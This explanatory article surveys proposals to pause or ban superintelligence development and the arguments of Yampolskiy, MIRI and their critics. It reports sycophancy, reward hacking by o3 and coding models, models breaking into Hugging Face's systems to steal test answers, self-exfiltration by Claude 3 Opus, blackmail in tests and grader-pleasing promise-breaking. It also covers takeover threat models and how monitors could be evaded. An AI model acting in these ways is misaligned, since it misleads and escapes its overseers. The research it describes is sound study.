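# Halting AI Development as an Answer to the Alignment Problem: The Proposals and Why They Are Dismissed

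## What a halt would mean

Some researchers, campaigners and legislators believe the surest way to avoid a dangerous superintelligence is not to build one. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. It does not exist yet, but many AI companies say they are trying to build it, and nobody has shown how to make such a system reliably do what people want. Those who favour a halt want development to stop before it reaches superintelligence, either for some months, until that technical problem is solved, or permanently. Such proposals go back at least to 2000. No government has adopted one, and people in the AI field have usually dismissed them.

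### The alignment problem

Aligning an AI system means making it reliably pursue what its developers, or humanity, intend. This is hard because developers shape a model's behaviour through training rather than by writing rules. In reinforcement learning, one stage of that training, they give the model a prompt, rate its responses, and adjust it so that highly rated responses become more likely and low-rated ones less likely. These ratings, or reward signals, are a proxy for what the developers want, and training reinforces highly rated responses even when they are not what the developers want.

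In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Among other changes, it added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the changes together probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The company's tests before launch had mostly looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the users who tried it seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. The company began withdrawing it within days.

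The evidence so far suggests that this is not a misunderstanding that cleverer models will outgrow. METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a particular calculation. The model's code instead looked up the answer that the scoring system had already worked out, returned it, and disabled part of the timing, so that the program appeared to run almost infinitely fast. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that the testers then asked o3 ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered no every time.

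Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking or specification gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four pairs of models before and after the reinforcement learning that teaches step-by-step reasoning. In every pair, the later model gamed its task more often, by 32 to 170 percent. Newer models still do this. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave recent coding models 20 hard programming tasks in a sealed environment that did not contain the answers. Nearly every model searched for the answers, first in the project's history and then across the rest of the disk.

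METR considered the cheating it saw fairly harmless because it was easy to spot. In a more serious case in July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They did this to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Hugging Face itself contained the intrusion.

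The fear about superintelligence is that such a gap will open in a system too capable for anyone to correct afterwards. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants development stopped. They argue that a capable enough AI could permanently disempower humanity, either deliberately, to keep people from building rivals to it, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that don't include human survival. They note that experts disagree about the odds, and that many put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10 percent.

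### What there is to stop

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers build more capable models mainly by using more chips and finding better algorithms.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive (16 of Nvidia's H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025) and come from a concentrated supply chain. Most proposals would limit compute because a regulator can find and count these chips.

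Algorithms are much harder to control than compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take a hundredth of that in a little over four years, so a fixed ceiling on compute would limit capability less each year. A single discovery can also equal years of ordinary progress. The transformer, the design underlying today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold by itself. A halt meant to last would therefore have to cover research as well as large training runs, and restrictions on research are much less popular. A government could stop the training of new models while still allowing finished ones to run.

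The urgency of a halt depends on the pace of AI progress, which in late 2026 is very fast, partly because AI now does much of the work. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build more capable AI, which then builds the next generation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The length of the software tasks that Claude models could complete, measured in human working time, had grown from about four minutes in March 2024 to about twelve hours two years later. People still chose the problems and decided which results to trust. By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability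 to build its successors. Reuters' *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026) reported that some executives still put recursive self-improvement three to five years away. The two statements are compatible if the executives mean a process that needs little or no human help and Amodei means one that has started with people still involved. Safety work has not kept up. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, quoted in Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026), believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

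### From pacing to renunciation

"Halt" covers any stop to the development of more capable AI, however long. The mildest proposal, pacing, limits how fast capabilities advance but doesn't stop development, so it has no end date. Amodei says it "does not mean halting model training". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei wants the limits to cover companies in democratic countries first and the rest of the world if possible.

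A pause is a halt intended to be temporary. In a conditional pause, some event ends it, and often some event starts it too. OpenAI has pledged to pause development if a model reaches the risk level its policy calls "critical", until it can build better controls. The pledge binds only OpenAI, which also judges whether the condition has been met. After the Hugging Face break-in, several outside experts thought OpenAI might have crossed that threshold, Nolan reports, but the company did not confirm whether it had. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its own model training.

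In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a legally binding conditional pause. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, describes a pause on advanced AI development that would last until a new federal agency was running and had set rules for reviewing models. Because this condition is administrative, the pause could end without any progress on the alignment problem.

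A fixed-term pause ends on a set date. The best-known call for one, an open letter of March 2023, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. A date is easier to check than a condition, but the safety work may not be finished by then. Ranking this above the conditional pause is a little arbitrary. A fixed-term pause starts at once, whereas some conditional pauses may never begin, but a conditional pause can last far longer if it does begin.

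The next kind of halt is prohibition, a legal ban on building a class of AI that would be lifted only under demanding conditions. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for such a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controllably and the public strongly supports building it. Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty to implement this kind of ban. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations worldwide, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. It would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. The restrictions might last for decades. The drafters' suggested conditions for lifting them include a years-long record of solving alignment problems and an established consensus that the methods work.

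The strongest position is that nobody should ever build superintelligence. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that no one will ever be able to control such a system, so there is no condition under which a halt could end. The Sanders–Casar bill also includes a permanent ban alongside its temporary pause, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). How much the ban would stop depends on the definition of superintelligence, which the bill's summary gives as any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. This is a much lower bar than greatly exceeding the best humans at nearly everything, and a prosecutor could arguably apply it to some models already in use.

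### What would carry on

Few of these proposals would switch AI off, though people sometimes take a halt to mean that. Pacing would let every kind of work continue, and the 2023 letter covered only the training of systems more powerful than any that existed at the time. Even the MIRI treaty, one of the strictest proposals, would let people keep using current models and explicitly exempts narrow, application-specific systems such as self-driving cars.

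Alignment research could also continue on the models that already exist. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong, and his point does not depend on building stronger ones.

The stricter versions would still disrupt computing and research. Under the treaty, anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips in one place would have to keep them in a monitored facility, and some machine-learning research would become illegal. Training DeepSeek-R1, a model that was already public in early 2025, took about four times the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, so nobody could lawfully repeat it. Alignment researchers could not run experiments that require training large new models.

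### Three separate claims

People arguing over these proposals tend to conflate three claims: that a halt would reduce the risk, that the reduction would outweigh the halt's drawbacks, and that governments or companies could bring a halt about. The case for a halt depends on all three, so a critic needs to refute only one. Most dismissals are objections to one claim but sound like rejections of the whole idea.

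Amodei disputes the first claim as it applied to the early calls for a pause. He writes that in 2023 it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones they had. That objection holds only while models are weak, and he now thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment. However, he wants to gain that time by pacing development rather than halting it.

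The second claim is about what people would give up. Amodei expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, people would die because of a delay. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would forgo useful capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, give up the American lead and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, but they think the alternative is worse. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe far below 10 percent could reasonably reject the treaty because of these same drawbacks.

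Another objection is that a halt isn't feasible, because whoever stops gives the lead to a rival who doesn't. The US Treasury made this race objection in September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). The objection may well be correct about China, but it doesn't settle whether a pause that both countries kept would make people safer or be worth its drawbacks. Someone could accept it in full and still think that governments should be trying hard to get an agreement. Even Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist.

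The three claims affect one another, and whether any of them is true depends on which halt is under discussion. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, whereas an agreement between the two countries that they did not enforce on anyone else might hold for a couple of years. A halt that few countries join is therefore easier to arrange but provides less safety, and a longer halt means giving up more of AI's benefits.

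## Roman Yampolskiy's case for never building superintelligence

Yampolskiy has argued at greater length than anyone else that only a permanent halt is safe, but the idea of giving up a technology because nobody could contain it predates today's AI.

### Bill Joy and relinquishment

Bill Joy was chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems when Wired magazine published his essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He warned about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, and thought intelligent robots possible by 2030. All three worried him because they could produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, a self-copying germ or robot can spread beyond anyone's control. He also expected small groups to be able to create such things with knowledge alone, without the rare materials and large facilities that nuclear weapons had required.

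Joy considered two other ways out. People could leave Earth, but most would stay behind, and those who left might take the danger with them. They could build defensive shields, but he thought these would arrive too late and be at least as dangerous as the threats. He therefore proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. As a precedent, he cited the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally because they were hard to create but would then be easy for others to copy. He admitted that enforcement would be harder for commercial technologies. It would need inspections on an unprecedented scale, and companies and individuals would lose some privacy.

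*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, a reply to Bill Joy published in May 2000, called his thoughts about relinquishment unrealistic and accused him of ignoring earlier work. AI has turned out easier to relinquish than Joy feared in one respect, because knowledge alone is not yet enough to build a frontier model. Training one still requires chips that inspectors can count.

### Four limits on control

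Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that a superintelligence would escape control no matter who built it or how good their intentions were, whereas Joy mostly feared accidents and malicious people. Yampolskiy asks how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence", and concludes that it can't.

Yampolskiy first argues that no person could predict every decision of a superintelligence. Anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions and would therefore be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. But safety may require much less than exact prediction. Someone who can't predict a chess program's next move can still be sure it will be legal, because the software allows only legal moves. Nobody has written equivalent rules for a system that acts in the whole world. In a September 2026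 interview on the podcast The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy compared a program that books flights with one that does new physics. A tester can list the ways a flight booking might go wrong, but not the ways an unknown invention might.

The next limit is on explanation. A neural network is an enormous table of numbers, and Yampolskiy holds that some of its decisions have no explanation that is both fully accurate and simple enough for a human to understand. That is plausible for complete explanations, but researchers already get useful partial ones. In *Against Coercion* (2026), the philosopher Maria Sekatskaya describes recent work on Anthropic's Claude models in which researchers could tell from a model's internal activity that it had recognised a test scenario as fake, before it had written anything. She doubts that such methods will keep working, since a deceptive model could also learn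 to disguise its internal activity.

The third limit is verification, and the mathematics behind it needs its own section. The fourth is control. Yampolskiy argues that whatever controls a superintelligence must be at least as intelligent as it is, so people would need a second superintelligence to control the first, and a third to control the second. He also offers the paradox that an AI given the order "Disobey!" breaks the order whether it obeys or disobeys. This argument is weak because, although it proves that no system can follow every conceivable order, a system could decline a self-contradictory one without hurting anyone.

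Yampolskiy compares people under a superintelligence to babies, whose far more intelligent parents are devoted to their welfare but are in charge. He thinks people could at best end up in the same position, "either protected or respected, but not both". He is therefore asking for more than alignment. A superintelligence that reliably pursued what humanity intends would be aligned, but he would still call it uncontrolled if it could overrule people for their own good. A reader who would settle for a superintelligence that acts like a good parent can accept this part of his argument and still think alignment is possible.

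He places the burden of proof on anyone who thinks control is achievable, since nobody has published a proof that it is. But saying that control is impossible is also a very strong claim. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, who warns that such a claim covers every approach anyone will ever think of and that a single counterexample would refute it. He also quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks early failures to solve a problem are little evidence of how hard it is. Experts can change their views. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI and for years one of the most alarmed people in the field, told Goldman (2026) that his new research had made him more optimistic about safety "by a big margin". In the interview eight months later, Yampolskiy said he knew of no proposed mechanism that would scale to superintelligence.

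### What a verifier cannot do

The mathematical core of the case is a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. It applies to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack, such as never giving a harmful output. Rice proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether the program has such a property.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, explain why with a thought experiment. Suppose someone has written a perfect verifier, which reads any program and reports whether it is aligned. A saboteur could then write a program that runs a copy of the verifier on the program's own code. If the verdict is "aligned", the program gives a harmful output. If the verdict is "misaligned", it gives only harmless outputs. The verdict is wrong either way, so a perfect verifier can't exist.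 Alan Turing had used much the same argument to show that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will ever stop running.

The theorem is about all possible programs at once, including those written to fool the verifier. It does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. Melo and colleagues point out that developers could start with components that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it. They could build infinitely many programs this way, all with the property. In the simplest design, a second program, the judge, checks each of the model's outputs and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. If the model and the judge always finish running, no rejected output can get out.

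This guarantee is only as good as the judge, and nobody knows how to write a judge that captures human values, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge. They also note that the guarantee covers single outputs, so it may fail once a developer runs the model in a loop as an agent, unless the agent has to stop after a fixed number of steps. Finally, they note that testing a finite model on every possible input is possible in principle but impractical, because even a 100-bit input, about a dozen letters, has more than 10³⁰ possible values.

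Yampolskiy anticipates the objection that researchers could design a safe AI rather than having to check one "as if gifted to us by aliens". He accepts that a programmer can fully verify a program that plays noughts and crosses, and that researchers could in theory design a safe AI, but he thinks they probably won't. A leading machine-learning conference might draw 10,000 people and its safety workshop 100. Even if each safety researcher were ten times as productive as the others, the chance that one of them would build the first general AI would be only about 9 percent. Otherwise, he says, people would face an arbitrary system that nobody had designed for safety.

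That figure is a guess about who will build superintelligence first, not about what is mathematically possible. It supports putting different people in charge of AI development at least as well as it supports never building superintelligence. Yampolskiy's argument about how developers work is stronger. They train frontier models instead of assembling them from proven parts, so today's models are more like something found than something designed.

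*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) argues that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a trait such as being moral or contained, so a general test might be possible. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a reply to Melo and colleagues. He grants that a verifier can certify one fixed system at one moment, and that narrow AI can stay certified. But he argues that a general AI would rewrite itself, and that, by Rice's theorem, no procedure can tell for every such system whether its safety will survive the next rewrite.

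The same gap appears here, because developers could build a system that accepts only rewrites that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita argues that each safeguard of this kind gives up some generality, speed of checking or certainty. He may be right, but the theorem doesn't rule out a system that gives up some generality and still greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly everything.

The lack of a general test also does not make a program dangerous. Rice's theorem applies to word processors too, and people use them anyway because they can tolerate an occasional crash. The theorem supports a permanent ban only if a superintelligence must never fail.

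### The demand for perfection

Yampolskiy argues that a controlled superintelligence would have to stay safe forever, however capable it became and whoever hacked it. On The Great Simplification he called this a "perpetual safety machine" and compared it to a perpetual motion machine. He is known for putting the chance that AI causes human extinction above 99 percent. He explained in the interview that this figure is just a way of stating that control is impossible, as someone might put the odds of building a perpetual motion machine at zero. The figure is therefore not separate evidence and should not persuade anyone who doubts the impossibility argument.

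Yampolskiy's proposals have become stricter. In 2020 he wanted people to consider limited moratoriums and partial bans, and he called for more funding for safety research because a safer AI was worth having even if a perfectly safe one was not available. By September 2026 he was saying, "A pause is not enough. It has to be a permanent ban." He would still allow narrow systems, such as a model that only folds proteins. His impossibility argument is much the same in both years, so it can't explain why he changed his mind about policy. He now expects recursive self-improvement to begin around 2027, which would leave little time for safety research to make AI safer.

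Tam Hunt, a scholar of philosophy and neuroscience, goes further, counting safety research as part of the danger. His opinion essay in Scientific American, *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, starts from Yampolskiy's conclusion. Hunt argues that any safety method will work only with some probability, and that a superintelligence would find any remaining flaw. Work on "safer AI" therefore encourages companies to carry on because they believe somebody will have a solution in time. Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of AI safety, told Hunt that nothing in the real world is perfect, but some things are good enough and others are not. Yampolskiy also disagreed with Hunt, telling him that safety research might raise the chance of success from 1 percent to perhaps 2 percent.

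Hunt's claim needs evidence that companies would have moved more slowly without safety research, but his essay gives none. That research has also supplied much of the case for stopping, including METR's tests of models that cheat. Hunt's remedy, a global pause while people debate, is oddly mild, because if no solution will ever exist, the debate could only end in a permanent ban.

### How small risks add up

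The best argument for demanding perfection is that a superintelligence would have to stay safe indefinitely. Yampolskiy holds that every security system eventually fails, and that if one hasn't failed yet, people should "just wait longer".

If the chance of disaster is 1 percent in each year, given that none has happened before, the chance of getting through 100 years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. The chance of disaster is therefore about 63 percent within a century, and over 99 percent within 500 years. Any constant yearly risk, however small, makes disaster practically certain eventually.

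If the risk starts at 1 percent a year but halves every decade, the yearly risks add up to 10 percent in the first decade, 5 in the second, 2.5 in the third and so on. Their total never exceeds 20 percent. Because disaster can happen only once, the overall chance of it is slightly lower and levels off near 18 percent.

So the conclusion rests on the assumption that the yearly risk does not fall towards zero fast enough. Yampolskiy believes this because the system would keep changing, hackers would keep attacking it, and each repair could introduce new flaws. But engineers usually make a technology safer as they gain experience with it, and an aligned superintelligence could help find its own faults. No one has data on which of these effects would be stronger.

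Even the hopeful version leaves a chance of catastrophe of more than one in six, which most people would refuse. But the total depends heavily on the starting risk. A risk that started at 0.1 percent a year and halved every decade would add up to about 2 percent. That is a reason to wait until the risk is low, which is closer to MIRI's case for a halt until alignment is solved than to a permanent ban.

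A ban can fail too. If there is a 1 percent chance each year that someone breaks it and builds a superintelligence, the chance of that happening within a century is again 63 percent. Even then, alignment researchers could have used the years before the ban failed.

### Why *Against Coercion* rejects a freeze

In a November 2026 paper, Sekatskaya agrees with Yampolskiy that people could not control a superintelligence permanently, because they would have to anticipate every countermeasure of a faster and more intelligent opponent. But she does not share his expectation that it would discard any concern for people. She argues that it might choose to keep that concern if people treated it as an agent with rights. She still grants that never building superintelligence is "the only absolute guarantee", as long as the freeze is permanent and universal.

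She objects to a freeze only on grounds of feasibility. There is no authority above states to enforce one, and military and political leaders already make the race objection. She notes that the 2023 call for a pause produced no pause, and that the industry leaders who now want to slow down don't want to stop. She sees "virtually no chance" of a voluntary freeze. Yampolskiy answers on The Great Simplification that leaders who want to keep power have every reason not to build something that would take it from them. That gives them a motive to agree to a freeze, but it doesn't help them check that others are complying.

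Sekatskaya rules out both a freeze and control, and instead proposes a social contract between people and AI systems. She thinks a superintelligence would seize power mainly because people can switch it off or retrain it. She cites an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy itself out of its developer's reach in 35 to 80 percent of cases under one set of conditions that threatened its values, compared with 0.5 percent in the baseline. Her contract would make it a crime to delete such a system, and would let the system own the computers it needs and its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. A takeover would then be an unnecessary risk, and other AI systems would help suppress any system that attempted one.

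She admits that this guarantees nothing. She also requires a freeze to be permanent and universal, but requires the contract only to be promising. Yet the contract would need governments to give up their power to switch off the most capable AI systems, which seems at least as hard to agree on as a freeze and much harder to reverse. It also depends on AI systems continuing to need people to run power grids and supply chains, and she concedes that an advanced system might eventually automate all of that work.

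## MIRI's case for halting until alignment is solved

Researchers at MIRI fear superintelligence as much as Yampolskiy does, but they think people could in principle build a safe one. They don't expect anyone to manage it soon, or with today's methods, so they want development to stop until someone works out how.

MIRI spent about two decades on the alignment problem. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had lost hope of a solution by April 2022, when he announced in a post that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". Kraus (2025) recounts in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that the post was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but in it Yudkowsky wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve the problem, "or even try very hard". In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, a former Google engineer who is now MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It,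 Everyone Dies*. MIRI's *The Problem*, a free essay from the same year, makes much the same case more briefly.

### The argument in five steps

1. AI will not stop at human ability. Once computers can do a task at all, they usually overtake people at it soon afterwards. The program AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to beating any human in three days, without seeing a human game. Transistors also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and a company can add chips to an AI far more easily than evolution can enlarge a brain.

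2. A superintelligence will pursue goals. MIRI does not mean that it will have feelings or desires, only that it will keep pushing the world towards some particular result, as a chess program keeps trying to win. Long projects need this persistence, and companies want AI that can carry out long projects. But people who try to retrain such a system or switch it off are obstacles to whatever it is pursuing.

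3. Training will not give it the goals its developers intended. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans ended up with a taste for sweet and fatty food, which served that end only until they invented junk food. MIRI expects training to leave an AI with similar stand-ins for what its developers wanted. Developers can reward behaviour, but they have no method for putting a chosen goal into a model or checking that it is there.

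4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals will kill everyone. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and fewer rivals, and people both use resources and might build a rival AI. As a minimum, MIRI pictures a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than normal and so get through almost two centuries of thought each week. Experiments would slow them down, but MIRI thinks they would still win easily.

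5. There will be no second try. Researchers can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over. The methods then have to work first time on a system that could, because a failure at that point leaves nobody to learn from it.

MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments intervene aggressively and soon. In October 2026, Soares said on a podcast that he thought humanity more likely than not had less than ten years left, according to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026). He compared his confidence to being sure that the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen would beat him at chess without knowing which piece would deliver checkmate.

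The book's thesis applies to any superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques", as quoted in The Decoder's *"If anyone builds it, everyone dies," researchers warn*. A better technique would therefore remove the reason for the halt, but no technique could satisfy Yampolskiy.

### Why it would take decades

MIRI considers three ways of coping with a misaligned superintelligence and rejects them all. Developers could bury it underground with no network or human contact, but then it would be useless. They could deceive it about its situation, but a system with a detailed picture of the world would notice the contradictions. Or they could have other AIs do the alignment research, but MIRI thinks this is unsafe while those AIs are also unaligned.

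One company's decision to stop would not prevent less careful companies from continuing, so MIRI wants a worldwide ban, with tight control over chips, until scientists agree that people can build a superintelligence without destroying themselves. As a first step, it proposes an "off switch". Governments would find out who is developing advanced AI, track the hardware, confine the work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agree on who can order a shutdown. They could use the same system for lesser emergencies, such as a flood of bot-written misinformation during an epidemic, so MIRI hopes it will attract people who would not support a ban. MIRI's draft treaty sets out the ban in more detail.

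MIRI suggests in the essay that alignment could take "multiple generations of researchers". It offers no calculation for this, and its reasons concern people as much as technology. It argues that very few experts can recognise an alignment proposal that would get everyone killed. Whoever organised a crash programme would have to identify these experts among many people with strong incentives to oversell their own ideas, and then let them reject every proposal if necessary. MIRI also points to OpenAI, which in July 2023 announced a team to align superintelligence and admitted that its existing methods would not scale that far. OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later. Jan Leike, who had led the team, said the company had severely under-resourced it.

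Evidence that alignment research has been small and badly run is a poor basis for estimating that a solution will take decades, because a well-funded field with different leaders might fix those problems sooner. But MIRI's condition for ending the halt is a scientific consensus, so the case for starting one would be unaffected even if the estimate were far too long.

### Raising human intelligence

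Yudkowsky and Soares favour using the halt to make people more intelligent, in the hope that some of them could then solve alignment. This fits MIRI's view that alignment research is short of people who can tell a good proposal from a lethal one. It also fits a long halt, since if the enhancement were done on embryos, the first enhanced researchers would need about twenty years to grow up.

Enhancing human intelligence would not fix everything MIRI complains about, because more intelligent people can also oversell their ideas, perhaps more convincingly. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that the proposal undermines the rest of MIRI's case, because if superintelligent humans would be acceptable, then so would superintelligent AIs that were morally similar to humans. That is true, but MIRI doubts that anyone can train an AI to be morally similar to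 humans. Enhanced researchers also would not have to be superintelligent. They might only need to be somewhat better at alignment than today's best researchers, and they would still have human motives and lifespans.

One reader of the essay by Barnett and colleagues had a different worry, that a single superintelligent human with selfish preferences could also cause a disaster. This is a reason not to take enhancement very far. It also gives Barnett and colleagues less reason to be reassured by human-like AI, since an AI could be dangerous without alien goals.

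### How confident to be

William MacAskill, a philosopher who reviewed the book, shares much of its alarm but is less certain. He thinks the risk of an AI takeover is high but not extremely high, between 1 and 40 percent, with his estimates towards the bottom of that range. MIRI's argument works only if all five of its steps are true. If each step has a 90 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the whole argument has about a 59 percent chance. For the whole argument to reach 90 percent, each step would need about 98 percent.

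MIRI replies that uncertainty about which goals a superintelligence would have is no reason for optimism, because most possible goals are incompatible with human survival, just as most lottery tickets lose. This argument supports the claim that wrong goals would lead to disaster much more than it supports the claim that training will produce wrong goals, which is the point on which MacAskill and MIRI disagree most.

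MacAskill would rather pursue many technical and political measures at once, including ways to slow AI down when it starts to improve itself. He worries that people who hear that only a decades-long ban can save them will give up. He once tried to persuade a donor who was rich enough to double philanthropic spending on AI safety to start giving. The donor took the risk of AI takeover seriously, but thought that "AI safety" meant stopping AI and that this would never happen, and was annoyed to hear the idea again.

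Supporters of a halt reply that the smaller measures won't reduce the risk to an acceptable level. One wanted it reduced to 0.1 percent and doubted that MacAskill's approach would get it below 50 percent.

A halt could still be justified on MacAskill's figures. Even 5 percent is a very large chance of losing everything, and he agrees that the option of slowing AI down in future would be extremely valuable. But an advocate who accepts 5 percent has to show that a halt would reduce the risk by more than less drastic measures would, and that the difference justifies what a halt would sacrifice. Timing also matters, and MacAskill has gone back and forth on whether AI should move faster or slower now. He has leaned slightly towards faster, partly because a shortage of chips would hold back the early stages of self-improvement if they came sooner.

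### Whether training controls goals

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, reject the third step. They complain that the book relies on parables about imaginary aliens and AIs, and that its theory would fit any evidence. When a model behaves well, Yudkowsky and Soares say that training would make it look friendly whether or not it was. The critics compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade biscuits plans to poison the office.

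Barnett and colleagues also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can alter a brain only through the genome, which holds none of what a person learns in life. Training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly, so they think it is more like a person's upbringing. A child who grows up where everyone thinks it wrong to charge interest on loans will very probably think so too. They write, "You do get what you train for." MIRI accepts that training is much less random than evolution, but argues that training also settles on the first simple solution that works, which may not be the one the developers had in mind.

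The book does offer some real cases, including models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated at coding and flattered users. Barnett and colleagues answer that these failings are rare and recognisably human. This is a fair reply to the claim that AI goals will be alien, but it does not show that the goals will be the ones developers intended.

The complaint about testing goes too far, because one part of the theory can be tested now. If MIRI is right, training should make a model pursue something that usually coincides with the developers' intention, rather than the intention itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested a version of this at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive AI. It examined whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to do what people want or to please its grader, the automated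 process that scores its answers. The two are normally impossible to tell apart, because the grader rewards what people want.

To tell whether a model was following its grader or its users, the researchers gave two copies of it opposite beliefs about what each preferred. They trained each copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides. In one set, the grader favoured one way of writing a piece of code and users favoured another. The other set reversed this. If each copy then wrote code the way its own grader preferred, the model was following the grader. The researchers put the beliefs into documents rather than the prompt because a capable model might take such a prompt for a test. They first checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained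 to please.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that had no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. The results changed comparatively little over the run when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and leadership.

A further test made the model choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. The results were:

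| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Changing what the grader rewarded roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in the run and multiplied them by almost 70 late in the run. Højmark and colleagues also examined gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. After training that deliberately taught it to cheat, its average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

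These results support MIRI's third step more than they support its critics. Extra training made the model depend more on its grader but not more on its developers. The late version was also honest when it expected honesty to be rewarded, so a developer who tested it under a grader that rewarded honesty would have found little wrong. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour might only teach such a model what graders reward in particular settings.

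But the book also says that an AI's mature preferences will be "practically impossible to predict", and a grader's approval is about the most predictable stand-in possible. Barnett and colleagues could fairly say that o3 learned what its developers trained it to do, which was to score well. The researchers also studied unfinished versions of the model, mostly on programming tasks, and the trend varied between tests. It is not known how much of the effect would survive safety training.

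MIRI's case for a halt depends most on this step. If developers could reliably give a superintelligence the goals they intended, the remaining danger would come from the developers and whoever controlled them. That danger might justify a halt, but for reasons that have little to do with alignment.

### Looking inside a model

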